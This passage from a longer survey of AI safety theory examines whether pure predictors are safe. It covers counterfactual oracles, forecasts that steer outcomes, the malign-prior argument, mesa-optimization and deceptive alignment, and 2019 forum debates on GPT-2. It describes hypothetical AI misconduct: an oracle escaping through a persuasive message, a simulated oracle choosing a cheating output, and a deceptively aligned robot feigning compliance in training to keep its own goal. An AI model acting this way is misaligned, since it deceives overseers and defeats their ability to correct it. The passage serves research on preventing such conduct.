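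Armstrong did not think that perverse donors were common. Real donors usually have a fairly fixed sum in mind, and a forecast seldom does more than nudge a situation already finely balanced. He was more worried about forecasts that change people's plans. If a trusted AI predicts that a profitable company will make nothing next year, the owner may conclude that some disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the forecast correct. Armstrong thought a simple predictor was unlikely to hit on a highly manipulative forecast suddenly, but he feared that it might gradually learn to make such forecasts by first discovering which of its ordinary ones tended to confirm themselves.

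### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive. Their method uses a proper scoring rule, meaning one that, like the logarithmic loss, gives the best expected mark to an honest prediction. Another example is minus the squared error, −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o is the oracle's output. If o has no influence on F, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

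E[(F − o)²] = Var(F) + (E[F] − o)²

If the answer o does not affect F, the oracle cannot change the first part, which is the variance of F, Var(F). The second part reaches its minimum of zero when o equals the expected value of F, E[F]. But if people read the answer and react to it, both Var(F) and E[F] may depend on o, and the oracle can improve its score by changing the world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On a small, random share of occasions, which they call erasures, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the true value and then pays the reward. On all other occasions the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people see what it wrote. If *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is *I* × S(F, o), where S is the scoring rule. Its expected value is

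P(erasure) × E[S(F, o) | erasure]

The oracle's output does not affect the probability of an erasure. When an erasure happens, nobody sees the output, so it cannot affect F either. The argument about squared error therefore applies again, and the best output is o = E[F | erasure], the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that maximises reward and has at least one possible message that would persuade people to release it. In their basic model, any intelligent oracle sends that message because escaping brings the maximum reward. In the counterfactual version, escaping earns no reward because the oracle's episode ends before anyone reads the message.

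The design restricts what people can ask. A machine must be able to check the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoided real erasures by having the oracle plan for an imaginary world in which people see a blank screen. The system must then predict reactions to blank screens without ever having observed any. Holtman suggested learning from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions, which would have told them as little about the current question as a blank screen.

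Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is rewarded for answers that people read, but it can choose only from a short list of answers that its owners consider safe. It should also maximize only the reward for its next answer, since a series of harmless answers might add up to a dangerous one. For the same reason, splitting a 10-bit answer between two 5-bit oracles may be unsafe even if every 5-bit message is safe by itself. The design suits questions whose best answer stays the same when people learn it. It works badly when an unlikely outcome becomes likely once the oracle names it.

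### Diagrams of the incentive

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) drew the same argument as a diagram in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. The diagram has nodes for a system's answer, the state of the world and the system's reward, with arrows for causes. For an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the world, because people read the answer. Another runs from the world to the reward, because events decide whether the answer was correct. The system therefore has a reason to influence the world and can do so through its answer.

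A counterfactual oracle always lacks either the arrow from the answer to the world or the arrow from the world to the reward. The first is missing when the reward depends on events, because nobody reads the answer. The second is missing when people read the answer, because the reward is then fixed at zero.

In a second paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) applied the diagrams to ordinary supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with known answers. These answers don't depend on the system's output, so the diagram has no arrow from the output to the answers, and the system has no incentive to influence them. They added that after deployment such a system still acts as if its output had no effect on the answer, even where it does. That is close to the claim that a pure predictor has no goals, and Shane Legg,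 who had proposed a giant compressor in 2008, co-wrote both papers. The diagram supports only the claim about training. The claim about deployment is an assumption about how the trained system generalises, which a diagram of incentives cannot test.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried out the counterfactual oracle on a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units. They asked it to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure the profits were 25 for the first company, 24 for the second and so on down to zero. When investors and customers could see the forecast, it partly confirmed itself:

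published profit = 0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × prediction

For the company whose undisturbed profit is 6, the network learns to answer 6 because it trains only on erasures. When people read that answer, the actual profit is 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast *o* that came true after publication would have to satisfy *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which gives *o* = 10.5.

| | Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
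|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual answer | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Fixed point | 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

During training, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, while its error on published ones did not. The design should produce this result, since every forecast describes what would happen if nobody published it. Whether such forecasts are useful depends on what people want to know. An investor would prefer 7.8, or a forecast of 10.5 that came true. Someone who asks an oracle about future dangers wants to know what would happen if nobody were warned, so that it can be prevented.

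Retraining the network on published results would have led to a different forecast. Starting from 6, the forecasts would rise to 7.8, 8.88 and then about 9.5, approaching 10.5. They rise because each new forecast fits the results of the last, and the network never compares 10.5 with other possible forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain a 2020 theorem that repeated retraining converges like this if the loss is well-behaved and the model's influence on its data is weak enough.

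### Armstrong's four simulated oracles

In 2019 Armstrong compared four kinds of oracle in an artificial world designed to bring out their differences. At each step the oracle gives a number x between −5 and 5, and the world returns a random number y, whose mean f(x) and standard deviation both depend on x. The loss is (x − y)². The two fixed points are x = −2, where the standard deviation is 1 and the expected loss is 1, and x = 4, where the standard deviation is 4 and the expected loss is 16. Armstrong also put a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero, to represent cheating by hacking the system or tricking its users.

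The first oracle does not account for its own influence. Its first forecast is random, and each later one is the average of the outcomes so far. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 steps each. It settled at 4 in 69.3 percent of runs and got stuck at the lower limit of −5 in the other 30.7 percent. Outcomes tend to be higher than forecasts just above −2 and lower than forecasts below it, so the forecasts move away from −2 in whichever direction they start. Three-tenths of the starting range lies below −2, which is close to the share of runs that ended at −5.

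| Oracle | How it chooses its forecast | Final forecast | Expected loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | Average of past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries 11 whole numbers, then keeps the one with the lowest loss | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Does the same with 101 numbers, in steps of 0.1 | 2.5, the cheating output | 0 |
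| Counterfactual | Average of outcomes in erasures only | 1 | 1 in erasures |

The low-bandwidth oracle's two answers tie because the loss at −2 comes entirely from chance, while at −3 the outcome is always −4, so the forecast is always wrong by one. The high-bandwidth oracle could have chosen −2.5, in one sense the best honest option, with a loss of 0.25, but it chose the cheat, which was not on the low-bandwidth oracle's shorter list of answers.

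In the counterfactual case, the oracle's forecast was erased on one step in ten, and people saw a forecast of zero instead. The average outcome after a zero is 1, and the oracle soon learned to forecast 1. Armstrong gave its expected loss as (x − 1)², which falls to zero. This omits the variance of the outcome, which is also 1, so its loss is 1 on the scale used for the other three. When people read the forecast of 1, the average outcome is 2.

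The results for the first and third oracles are the most useful here. The high-bandwidth oracle is an agent in a minimal sense, since it compares the results of its outputs and repeats the best one, and it ends up cheating. The first oracle makes no such comparison and never cheats, but it does worst of all and drags the world to an extreme while doing so. Having no goal did not make it harmless. (The world was, of course, built to punish it.)

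### Why ordinary training does not reward steering

The difference between these two oracles also appears in the mathematics of training. Suppose a model has parameters θ and its use affects the data z that it later meets. If p(z | θ) is the probability of those data and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on them, the expected loss is

L(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p(z | θ) dz

The parameters appear twice, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, wrote it out. In simplified notation it is

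∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z | θ)]

The first term improves the model's fit to the data it has. The second changes the data by making low-loss situations more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first way of reducing the loss "learning" and the second "steering".

Standard predictive training uses only the first term. When the text is fixed in advance, as Byrnes's condition requires, the second term is zero. If developers later add web pages that people wrote under the model's influence, the second term is no longer zero, but standard training still omits it. Training takes the new pages as given and raises the probability of their words. A model that had somehow made people write more predictably would have a lower loss, but gradient descent would not reinforce whatever had caused the change.

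Reinforcement learning keeps the second term. The reward usually depends on the parameters only through what the system does and what happens next, so the second term, with reward in place of loss, is the whole gradient. Training therefore reinforces an output that earns reward by changing the world as readily as one that earns it by being a better answer.

In Armstrong's simulation, forecasts at the fixed point of 4 are right on average, so the first term is zero and ordinary training stays there. The second term is 8, so a lower forecast would reduce the expected loss. At 3, the forecast is too low by 1.33 on average, but outcomes vary less and the expected loss falls from 16 to about 10.8. A system trained on the full gradient would therefore move from a forecast that is right on average to a biased one, because the biased forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

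Outside AI safety, researchers often regard the missing term as a defect. Izzo and colleagues designed an algorithm that estimates both terms, in order to minimise the loss of a model in use, such as a bank's model of which customers will default. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) continues this line of work. So although the usual method of predictive training leaves out steering, developers could add it, and some would have commercial reasons to.

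Selecting among models can also introduce steering, because the gradient argument covers only adjustments to a single model. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if developers search for the training method with the best total score over a period of use, the search will favour methods that steer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore rules out even choosing among saved versions of a model by their errors after deployment.

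### Scoring rules that reward dishonest forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues studied a predictor that does take its influence into account. They assumed that it knows how each possible forecast would change the probabilities, and that it reports the forecast that maximises its expected score. They counted a forecast as honest if it was a fixed point, meaning that it matched the predictor's beliefs about what would happen after the forecast was announced.

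A version of the bank example with simpler numbers shows the problem. Suppose the chance of a run is 36 percent plus 0.4 times the forecast. The only fixed point is 60 percent, since 36 + 24 = 60. Measure the loss by the squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. With forecast p and true probability q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

An honest forecast of 60 percent has an expected loss of 0.240. A forecast of 80 percent raises the true chance to 68 percent and has an expected loss of 0.232, the lowest available. This forecast is off by 12 percentage points, but its expected loss is lower because 68 percent is further from 50 percent than 60 percent is, and events are easier to predict when their outcomes are nearly certain. The higher forecast improves the predictor's expected score but leaves the bank's depositors worse off.

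Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule, including the logarithmic one, there is a situation with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. They also showed that if a forecast's influence on the outcome is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. This second result excludes forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

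They also looked for better scoring rules. When there are two possible outcomes and the predictor's influence has a known limit, some rules can make the error arbitrarily small. But these rules attach exponentially higher stakes to some probabilities than to others, so a human expert might earn millions for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This last result is the relevant one for language models, because they choose among many thousands of possible next words.

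To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 1,000 random linear patterns of influence, and 948 of the simulations finished within the time limit. The average Euclidean distance was 0.10 between the forecast and the true probabilities, and 0.15 between the forecast and the fixed point. Nobody knows how well these random patterns match the influence of real forecasts.

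The same paper reports a more encouraging result for models that make a forecast, observe the outcome and then adjust the forecast by ordinary gradient steps. Under suitable conditions, such a model will tend towards fixed points, because each step treats the outcome as given. Which fixed point it reaches depends on incidental factors such as its initial forecast. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the same scores will instead tend towards the dishonest optimum, so knowing a system's loss function is not enough to tell whether training rewards it for steering outcomes.

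### Predictors that compete

A natural way around the problem is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a hospital treats a patient and what will happen if it does not. Because these forecasts specify how people will respond, they can influence the result much less. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes between accuracy under conditions that people can observe and accuracy under conditions they cannot. The second is harder to achieve because a false forecast about a rejected option is never tested.

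*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when predicted mortality exceeds 70 percent. Some patients have a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it, so no single forecast is accurate. A predictor that maximises its score would predict exactly 70 percent, and the unit would then withhold the extra care, which leads to the most deaths. Asking for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without, does not solve the problem by itself. The predictor can correctly forecast 90 percent mortality without the extra care and falsely forecast an even higher rate with it. The unit then withholds the extra care, and the predictor scores well because only the correct forecast can be checked against the outcome.

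Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. If two predictors are equally accurate, both receive zero, whatever the hospital does. Neither gains by pushing the hospital towards a more predictable choice, because that raises both scores by the same amount. A predictor can gain only by being more accurate than its rival about the choice the hospital actually makes. Hudson proved that under suitable decision rules the hospital takes its best action in every equilibrium, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum type can achieve this.

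The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that the decision-maker sticks to a particular rule for combining their forecasts. It also shows that predictors have a strict incentive to be honest only about the action the decision-maker takes. If one predictor had private information, or if the two could collude, the cancellation might fail.

In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson let the gradient run through the decision-maker's choice so that training would reward models for steering that choice. Models trained without competition became more accurate about whichever action was chosen but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's benefit levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring, overall accuracy and the benefit both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed steering from models that had already learned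 it, and a version with two slightly different predictors did so faster than removing the incentive alone.

### Applying the models to language models

None of these experiments used a language model. The networks were small, and in each case the designers wrote the rule for how forecasts changed the world. Only the mathematics carries over to language models, and only if its assumptions hold.

The theorems about dishonest forecasts assume a system that chooses outputs for the score they will receive after people react. A base model does not meet this assumption, because training on finished text never provides such a score. If someone asks a base model about a bank, it continues the text in a likely way, and no later event marks the answer as right or wrong. The two-term gradient is therefore good evidence that predictive training does not directly reward manipulation, but it does not prove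 that a trained network contains nothing that plans. Hudson lists several ways steering could appear without an explicit reward, including a model that has learned to search for high-scoring outputs and a model that learned from historical data but behaves differently once it can influence events. Only tests on trained models can show whether either happens.

The assumption does hold for some uses of language models. If a developer rewarded a model for public forecasts that later came true, the developer would be using reinforcement learning on outcomes that the forecasts help bring about. Oesterheld and colleagues analysed this case.

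Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at Oxford and DeepMind did serious mathematical work on predictors because they thought predictors might be dangerous, which is relevant to the charge of neglect. But Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that the oracle was an agent maximising reward, so that their safety proof would cover the worst case. Everitt and colleagues also treated question-answering systems as agents, and called reinforcement learning perhaps the most promising method for building AGI. The counterfactual oracle solves a problem for systems that learn from the consequences of their own answers, whereas GPT-2, which appeared in the same month as the first of the DeepMind papers, had learned from text that was already written.

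## Theoretical arguments that a predictor could contain an agent

Ordinary predictive training does not directly reward a model for changing the world, but this does not determine what kind of program the training finds. In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested to Legg that such a program could contain a self-improving AI, and two later arguments developed this idea in detail. Paul Christiano's 2016 argument is about an ideal predictor that no computer could run, while the other, from 2019, is about neural networks.

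### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff defined a method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. It keeps the programs whose output begins with the data seen so far, and gives each one a weight of two to the power of minus its length in bits. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), which treats language models as rough versions of the method, writes the total weight of a string x as

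M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101 and only two programs fit. One is 12 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints 01 five times, then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight, so the predictor assigns a probability of 256/257, or about 99.6 percent, to the next bit being 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the predictor uses only the longer one.

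This method has a remarkable guarantee. If a program of K bits produces the data, M(x) is never less than 2^(−K), so the predictor's total logarithmic loss is never more than K bits, however long the data go on. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses the same reasoning for mixtures of predictors in general. It adds that the halting problem rules out computing the universal mixture, or any good approximation to it. (The halting problem is the impossibility of a general method for telling whether a program will ever finish.)

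Researchers call these weights the universal prior. A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns before seeing any data. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) contrasts that name with a common view among Bayesians that no prior is universal and every justification of a prediction depends on starting assumptions. One such assumption here is the choice of programming language. It matters to Christiano's argument, which is about which programs are short, because a program can be short in one language and long in another.

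### Civilisations inside short programs

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published the argument in November 2016 in a blog post called *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He imagined people who record data from a camera, give the recording to Solomonoff's predictor and base economically important decisions on the predictions. He set aside the cost of computation. The argument then runs as follows:

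1. The obvious program for predicting the camera is fairly long. It must contain the laws of physics, pick out this camera from everything else in the universe and describe how it turns light into bits.
2. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Christiano thought that a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with two to four internal states could probably produce physics rich enough for life.
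3. In some of those universes, beings with preferences evolve and eventually control most of their surroundings.
4. Some of these beings discover that their universe is a short program. They realise that anyone who uses the universal prior is giving weight to what happens in it.
5. They work out the simplest ways in which a program might read bits out of their universe, and take control of what appears in those places.
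6. They work out who would use the universal prior for important decisions, choose one such user at random and write out the data that user would see. If their choice happens to match the camera, their program predicts the recording correctly and keeps its weight.
7. At a moment that suits them, they write something false, and the people with the camera act on it.

A random choice with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits to the description. An explanation's weight depends on its total length, so if the obvious explanation takes 1,000 bits and the one with the beings takes 990, the second has 1,024 times the weight. More data from the camera cannot change that ratio, because both explanations predict correctly until the beings decide to lie.

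The guarantee about total loss gives little protection, because it limits the total error but not its timing, and the beings need only one error at the right moment. With K at 1,000 bits, the predictor could still assign a probability of only 1/1,024 to the true outcome as many as 100 times. An oracle might choose a self-confirming prediction because it scores well, but the beings' lie scores badly, and they accept the loss of weight in exchange for influence.

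Christiano thought that, in the ideal case, such beings probably made up the largest part of the prior, perhaps by far, whenever someone used it for a meaningful decision. He found it plausible that their initial weight was above one in a million or one in a billion, equivalent to a description of only 20 to 30 bits. He was much less sure about real systems. According to *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), he considers the argument only possibly correct, rather than likely correct, for the advanced AI that people will end up building.

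### Which explanation is shorter

Michael Cohen challenged the argument in 2021, in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* He doubted that the beings could find out where their universe's output came from. In his example, the machine running their universe has 80 instructions about output, each with three possible settings, and the beings cannot tell from anything they observe which of the 3⁸⁰ combinations is the real one.

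Christiano admitted in the comments that his original post was "pretty unclear", but he did not think the beings needed this knowledge. They could influence many possible outputs at once, for instance by running experiments at unprecedented energies, arranging matter in star-sized clumps or building a quadrillion cameras. The obvious explanation also has to specify where the output comes from, and Christiano thought a random camera on Earth was a less likely source than the most conspicuous signals an advanced civilisation could make.

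In their 2025 essay in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter offer a third explanation of the data, which is that they come from a random "important and exploitable" world. The explanation then specifies which world and where in it. Christiano's explanation needs all of that plus a civilisation that decides to imitate such a world, so Cohen and Hutter think a predictor would rank theirs higher. They also argue that the beings have to locate the camera too, so this requirement gives the beings no advantage. They add that if Christiano's explanation were the simplest, people ought to believe that a demon is feeding them their experiences.

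The point about the camera's location seems right. The rest of the argument depends on how many bits it takes to define an important and exploitable world directly. Christiano had expected this to take many bits, because a program would have to describe the universal prior within itself, whereas a simulated civilisation could work it out. Nobody has calculated the length of either program, and the answer may depend on the programming language.

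Cole Wyeth, who used to reject the argument, gives a reason to take it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that its data come from somebody's sensors rather than, say, the inside of a star, so the obvious explanation needs extra bits to single out a place with intelligent life. An explanation involving beings who target only decision-makers avoids most of those bits. A person already knows that whoever makes predictions about the universe is part of it. This weakens the comparison with the demon, because the predictor could make wrong predictions based on an explanation that a sensible person would reject.

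Wyeth still saw many obstacles. The beings' universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and the beings would need a lot of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. He found no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposed a version of the predictor that a computer could run, limited to programs below a certain length and running time, with a similar guarantee about total loss. Another reader answered that the time limit would exclude any full simulation of our universe, so the search might instead find a clever prediction program with goals of its own, which could wait indefinitely before making a mistake that served those goals. The second reader offered to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the guarantee ruled this out.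 This version of the problem doesn't involve civilisations in other universes, and it is close to what Evan Hubinger and four co-authors had described in 2019.

### Training that finds an optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, though the person who designed it is. Gradient descent is also an optimizer, because it searches for good network parameters. If it finds a network that also runs a search of this kind, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" comes from the Greek for "below").

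Training selects a network by its outputs, so the network's own objective may differ from the one the developers chose. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would score the same in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that had learned to look for red things would competently go to the wrong place.

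They also offer a simple model of when training would favour an internal search. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, and producing a network that can do x bits of searching by itself costs f(x). The total optimisation applied to each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

In this model, a network's own search becomes more valuable as the situations it faces become more varied. Training effort is spread over all the situations, but the network can devote its whole search to the one at hand. Suppose the total training effort is 10,000, and producing a network with search power x uses x² of it. With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, which raises the total optimization applied to each situation only from 5,000 to 5,000.5. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50, which raises the total from 100 to 125.

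By this reasoning, the extreme variety of internet text suggests that a language model would benefit from searching. But Hubinger and colleagues note that the amount of search a network can do is limited by its computation when people use it (a GPT-type model has a fixed amount per word), and they expect time limits to discourage mesa-optimizers. They call their formula a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and it cannot be used to determine which effect is larger.

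"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) treats deceptive alignment as the most worrying case. In deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimizer performs well in training only to protect its own objective. In the paper's example, a robot is rewarded for reaching corner A of a grid, but its own objective is to reach corner B. It has five attempts, and training can change it only after the first and second attempts. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training changes its objective to reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the remaining three.

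### How far this applied to prediction

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they "largely focus on reinforcement learning", and took their main examples from it. They also wrote that optimisation "might in principle take place in any sufficiently expressive learned system". GPT-2 had appeared four months before their paper, but their example of another kind of training was generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data and a second tries to tell that data from real data.

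The passage closest to language models is about predicting people. It suggests that to predict human judgement, a system might have to run something like it, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". A system that can reason about people's planning could use the same machinery to plan for itself. The passage adds that modelling people may help with any data that people produced (which includes ordinary text), even when the task does not mention people.

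Deceptive alignment is harder to apply to a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues gave three conditions for it:

- The system's objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters.
- It must know that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) suggested that a system forecasting technology shares might meet the second condition for deceptive alignment, having a model of its own training objective, by reading about AI in its data. A language model could do the same. For the first condition, having an objective that extends across parameter updates, the most plausible cause the paper identified was a training task that rewarded planning across episodes. A language model learning from finished text has no such task, so the paper gives more reason to expect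 a predictor that performs search than one that is deceptively aligned. The paper said that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and described its own work as "still only speculative".

### Cohen and Hutter's replies

Cohen and Hutter discuss imitation learners, systems trained to predict what a person would do, including what a person would write next. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. They argue that a system that did so and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, which good training should prevent.

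Cohen and Hutter complain that people cite Hubinger and colleagues to support a claim about imitation, when the examples in that paper concern reinforcement learning. Hubinger maintains that the argument covers any kind of machine learning, so Cohen and Hutter write out a version for imitation learners and make two objections to it.

One argument is that a planner inside the network would have no reason to behave well now in order to act freely later if it believed the simplest model of its situation. Its choices have only ever affected a calculation that ends before the next parameter update, so the simplest model covers that calculation and nothing afterwards.

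The other objection is that gradient descent would remove the planner. A deceptive network must contain a part that predicts what people do, which Cohen and Hutter call the subimitator. During training, the planner's only useful job is approving the subimitator's answer, which requires no planning. The planner's parameters would improve the network's predictions more if they did something else, so training should gradually repurpose them. The planner can't prevent this, because withholding approval would make the predictions worse and lead to larger parameter changes.

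This second objection is persuasive if the planner and the subimitator are separate, but weaker if they share parameters, which could happen if imitating human planning requires real planning. Cohen and Hutter reply that a network trained on images and sounds will gradually lose its ability with sounds if training continues on images alone, and that unused scheming should decay in the same way. They concede that this argument depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive.

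Their other four replies are to Yudkowsky, David Krueger and Gwern Branwen:

| Argument that imitation is dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008: a predictor must direct its own thinking towards a goal, and will seize resources to do it better. | The part that directs the thinking has only ever affected a calculation, so it has no reason to consider effects on the outside world. |
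| Krueger, 2019: "do X optimally" may be a simpler description of the data than "do X as a person would". | No person in the data took over the world to make sure of X, so a good predictor can tell the two apart. |
| Branwen, 2022: a model may decide that it is continuing a story in which an AI takes over. | A human author cannot write a plan that would really work, so an imitation of one cannot either. |
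| Yudkowsky, 2023: a model that can simulate human planning contains the ability to plan. | Working out a plan inside a simulation does not carry it out. |

The replies rely on the model imitating people, but a model of the internet also predicts text written by AI systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, describes a resulting danger. If someone asks a predictor for a complete solution to AI alignment dated one year in the future, it may infer that the most likely author is a deceptive AI and write what that AI would write. This could happen even if the predictor had no goal of its own. The prediction would be imperfect but could still mislead its readers.

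Cohen and Hutter do not think that systems built on predictors are safe. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines the common practice of training a language model on rewards while penalising it for departing from its base model's probabilities. If the base model gives a harmful output a probability of 1/1,024, the penalty for choosing it is 10 bits, however much harm it does. The paper shows that this penalty does not reliably control the agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor.

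### What researchers believed before 2020

Four of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer date from before 2020. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index, lists a June 2018 post that criticises Christiano's argument and a July post that clarifies it. Vladimir Mikulik, who later co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, wrote the July post. By May 2019 Cohen had published *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a proposal for a safe AI, and offered prizes for comments on it. He paid Wei Dai $120 for pointing out that simulated aliens who predict accurately might have a short description.

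A few safety researchers had rejected the idea that a pure predictor must be harmless. They reasoned about program lengths and training, without observing any language model, and they were most certain about a predictor that nobody can build. Hubinger and colleagues said they offered theory instead of experiments because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems and thought it would be hard to tell whether an existing network was one.

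## Forum posts of 2019 on self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full one because it feared misuse. With GPT-2 as a working example, a few LessWrong users argued over the next nine months about whether a stronger model of this kind would be safe, and some of them changed their minds in public.

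### First reactions to GPT-2

In *Implications of GPT-2* (2019), a LessWrong post of about 120 words, the user Gurkenglas proposed having a future version of GPT-2 write one side of a Turing test, a conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. If the judge could not tell, people could use the model to imitate AI safety researchers. Gurkenglas wanted to arrange the imitations in a structure that Paul Christiano calls HCH, in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. This might be computationally feasible, since generating text takes much less computation than training. Gurkenglas described language models as "a source of superintelligence that doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers".

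At least one forum user thought that predictors lacked goals and might become extremely powerful. Commenters questioned both beliefs. One was "pretty sure" that GPT-2 could not sort a list of four small numbers, then became less sure, because "2,3" is probably more common online than "3,2". The commenter switched to the task of finding the median of five numbers, which they expected GPT-2 to get wrong at least one time in five. Someone later replied that GPT-3 could do arithmetic without any training in it.

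The same sceptic imagined that training might produce a network with the goal of a low loss on its current prediction. Once in use, the network might write something that led people to run it many more times, in situations that it could not distinguish from the present one and where its loss would be perfect. A defender of the post answered that there is no loss after training, and that a network that reasoned this way would do worse during training because its predictions do not affect which text it sees next. The sceptic later decided that the worry was about inner optimizers (the mesa-optimizers of *Risks from Learned Optimization*) and needed more thought. The defender, who had first said that training involved no model of the world, accepted that the network's parameters might contain one.

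A similar argument took place in the comments on *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2* (2019). One of the experiments tested whether the small public version of GPT-2 could tell if things like grace and corruption were good. It answered "No" 37 times out of 40 and did no better than chance. The commenters went on to discuss a superhuman version. One thought that any system able to answer complicated technical questions must model itself and its surroundings and know how to use resources for its goal. Another replied that, by that reasoning, a calculator would need the same abilities to multiply 100-digit numbers. A third argued that a language model only considers next words, just as the chess computer Deep Blue looked ahead but only considered chess moves.

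One commenter in this discussion argued that if people could radically improve GPT-2, it could help to make AI safe, and if they couldn't, it would not matter for AGI, so "GPT-2 is neutral or good". This is the closest thing in these threads to a reason for leaving language models alone. The argument leaves out the possibility that an improved model would be harmful, which other comments on the same page raised. They suggested that a model might accidentally reveal dangerous information, and that a model good enough to predict people who plan might contain something that planned.

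### An oracle with no concept of itself

On 22 July 2019 Steven Byrnes published *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, his first attempt at original work on AI safety. It proposed a system that builds a model of the world with no "me" in it. Such a system might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico was running an AI project without ever inferring that it was itself that project. His examples were Solomonoff's ideal predictor, a descendant of GPT-2 and an algorithm loosely based on the human neocortex.

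Instead of giving this system instructions, people would program it to search its model for the least improbable story in which somebody cures cancer in the next ten years. If a scientist in the story combined two therapies, people could then combine them. Byrnes thought manipulation, deception and self-preservation were "completely out of the question" for a system that did not know it was a calculation running on a physical machine.

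Byrnes saw a problem with asking the system a second question, such as how to cure Alzheimer's disease. By then newspapers would have reported that an oracle in Mexico had cured cancer, and the system would have added this to its model like any other fact. It might therefore predict that the scientists in Mexico would consult their oracle again, and its answer would depend on its prediction of what that oracle would say. Byrnes suggested asking instead how a group without access to an AI oracle would find the cure. The counterfactual oracle of 2017 avoids self-reference in much the same way.

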